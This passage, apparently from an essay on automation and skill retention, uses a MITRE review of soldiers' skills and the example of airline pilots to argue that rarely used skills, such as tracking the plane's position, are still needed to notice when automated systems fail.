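A rarely used skill may still be worth maintaining. *Lessons Lost* (2021), MITRE's review of skill retention, points out that soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks they may never perform for real. An airline pilot may likewise never have to recover from a stall outside a simulator, but a pilot who does will have only seconds to do it correctly.

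The third question is easy to answer too optimistically, because people may need the skill just to notice that the machine has failed. A pilot who no longer keeps track of the plane's position can't tell that the flight computer is following the wrong route, so the time for dealing with the error may run out before anyone starts. An airline might therefore decide that its pilots no longer need to fly a whole approach by radio beacons, but should still practise working out roughly where they are.
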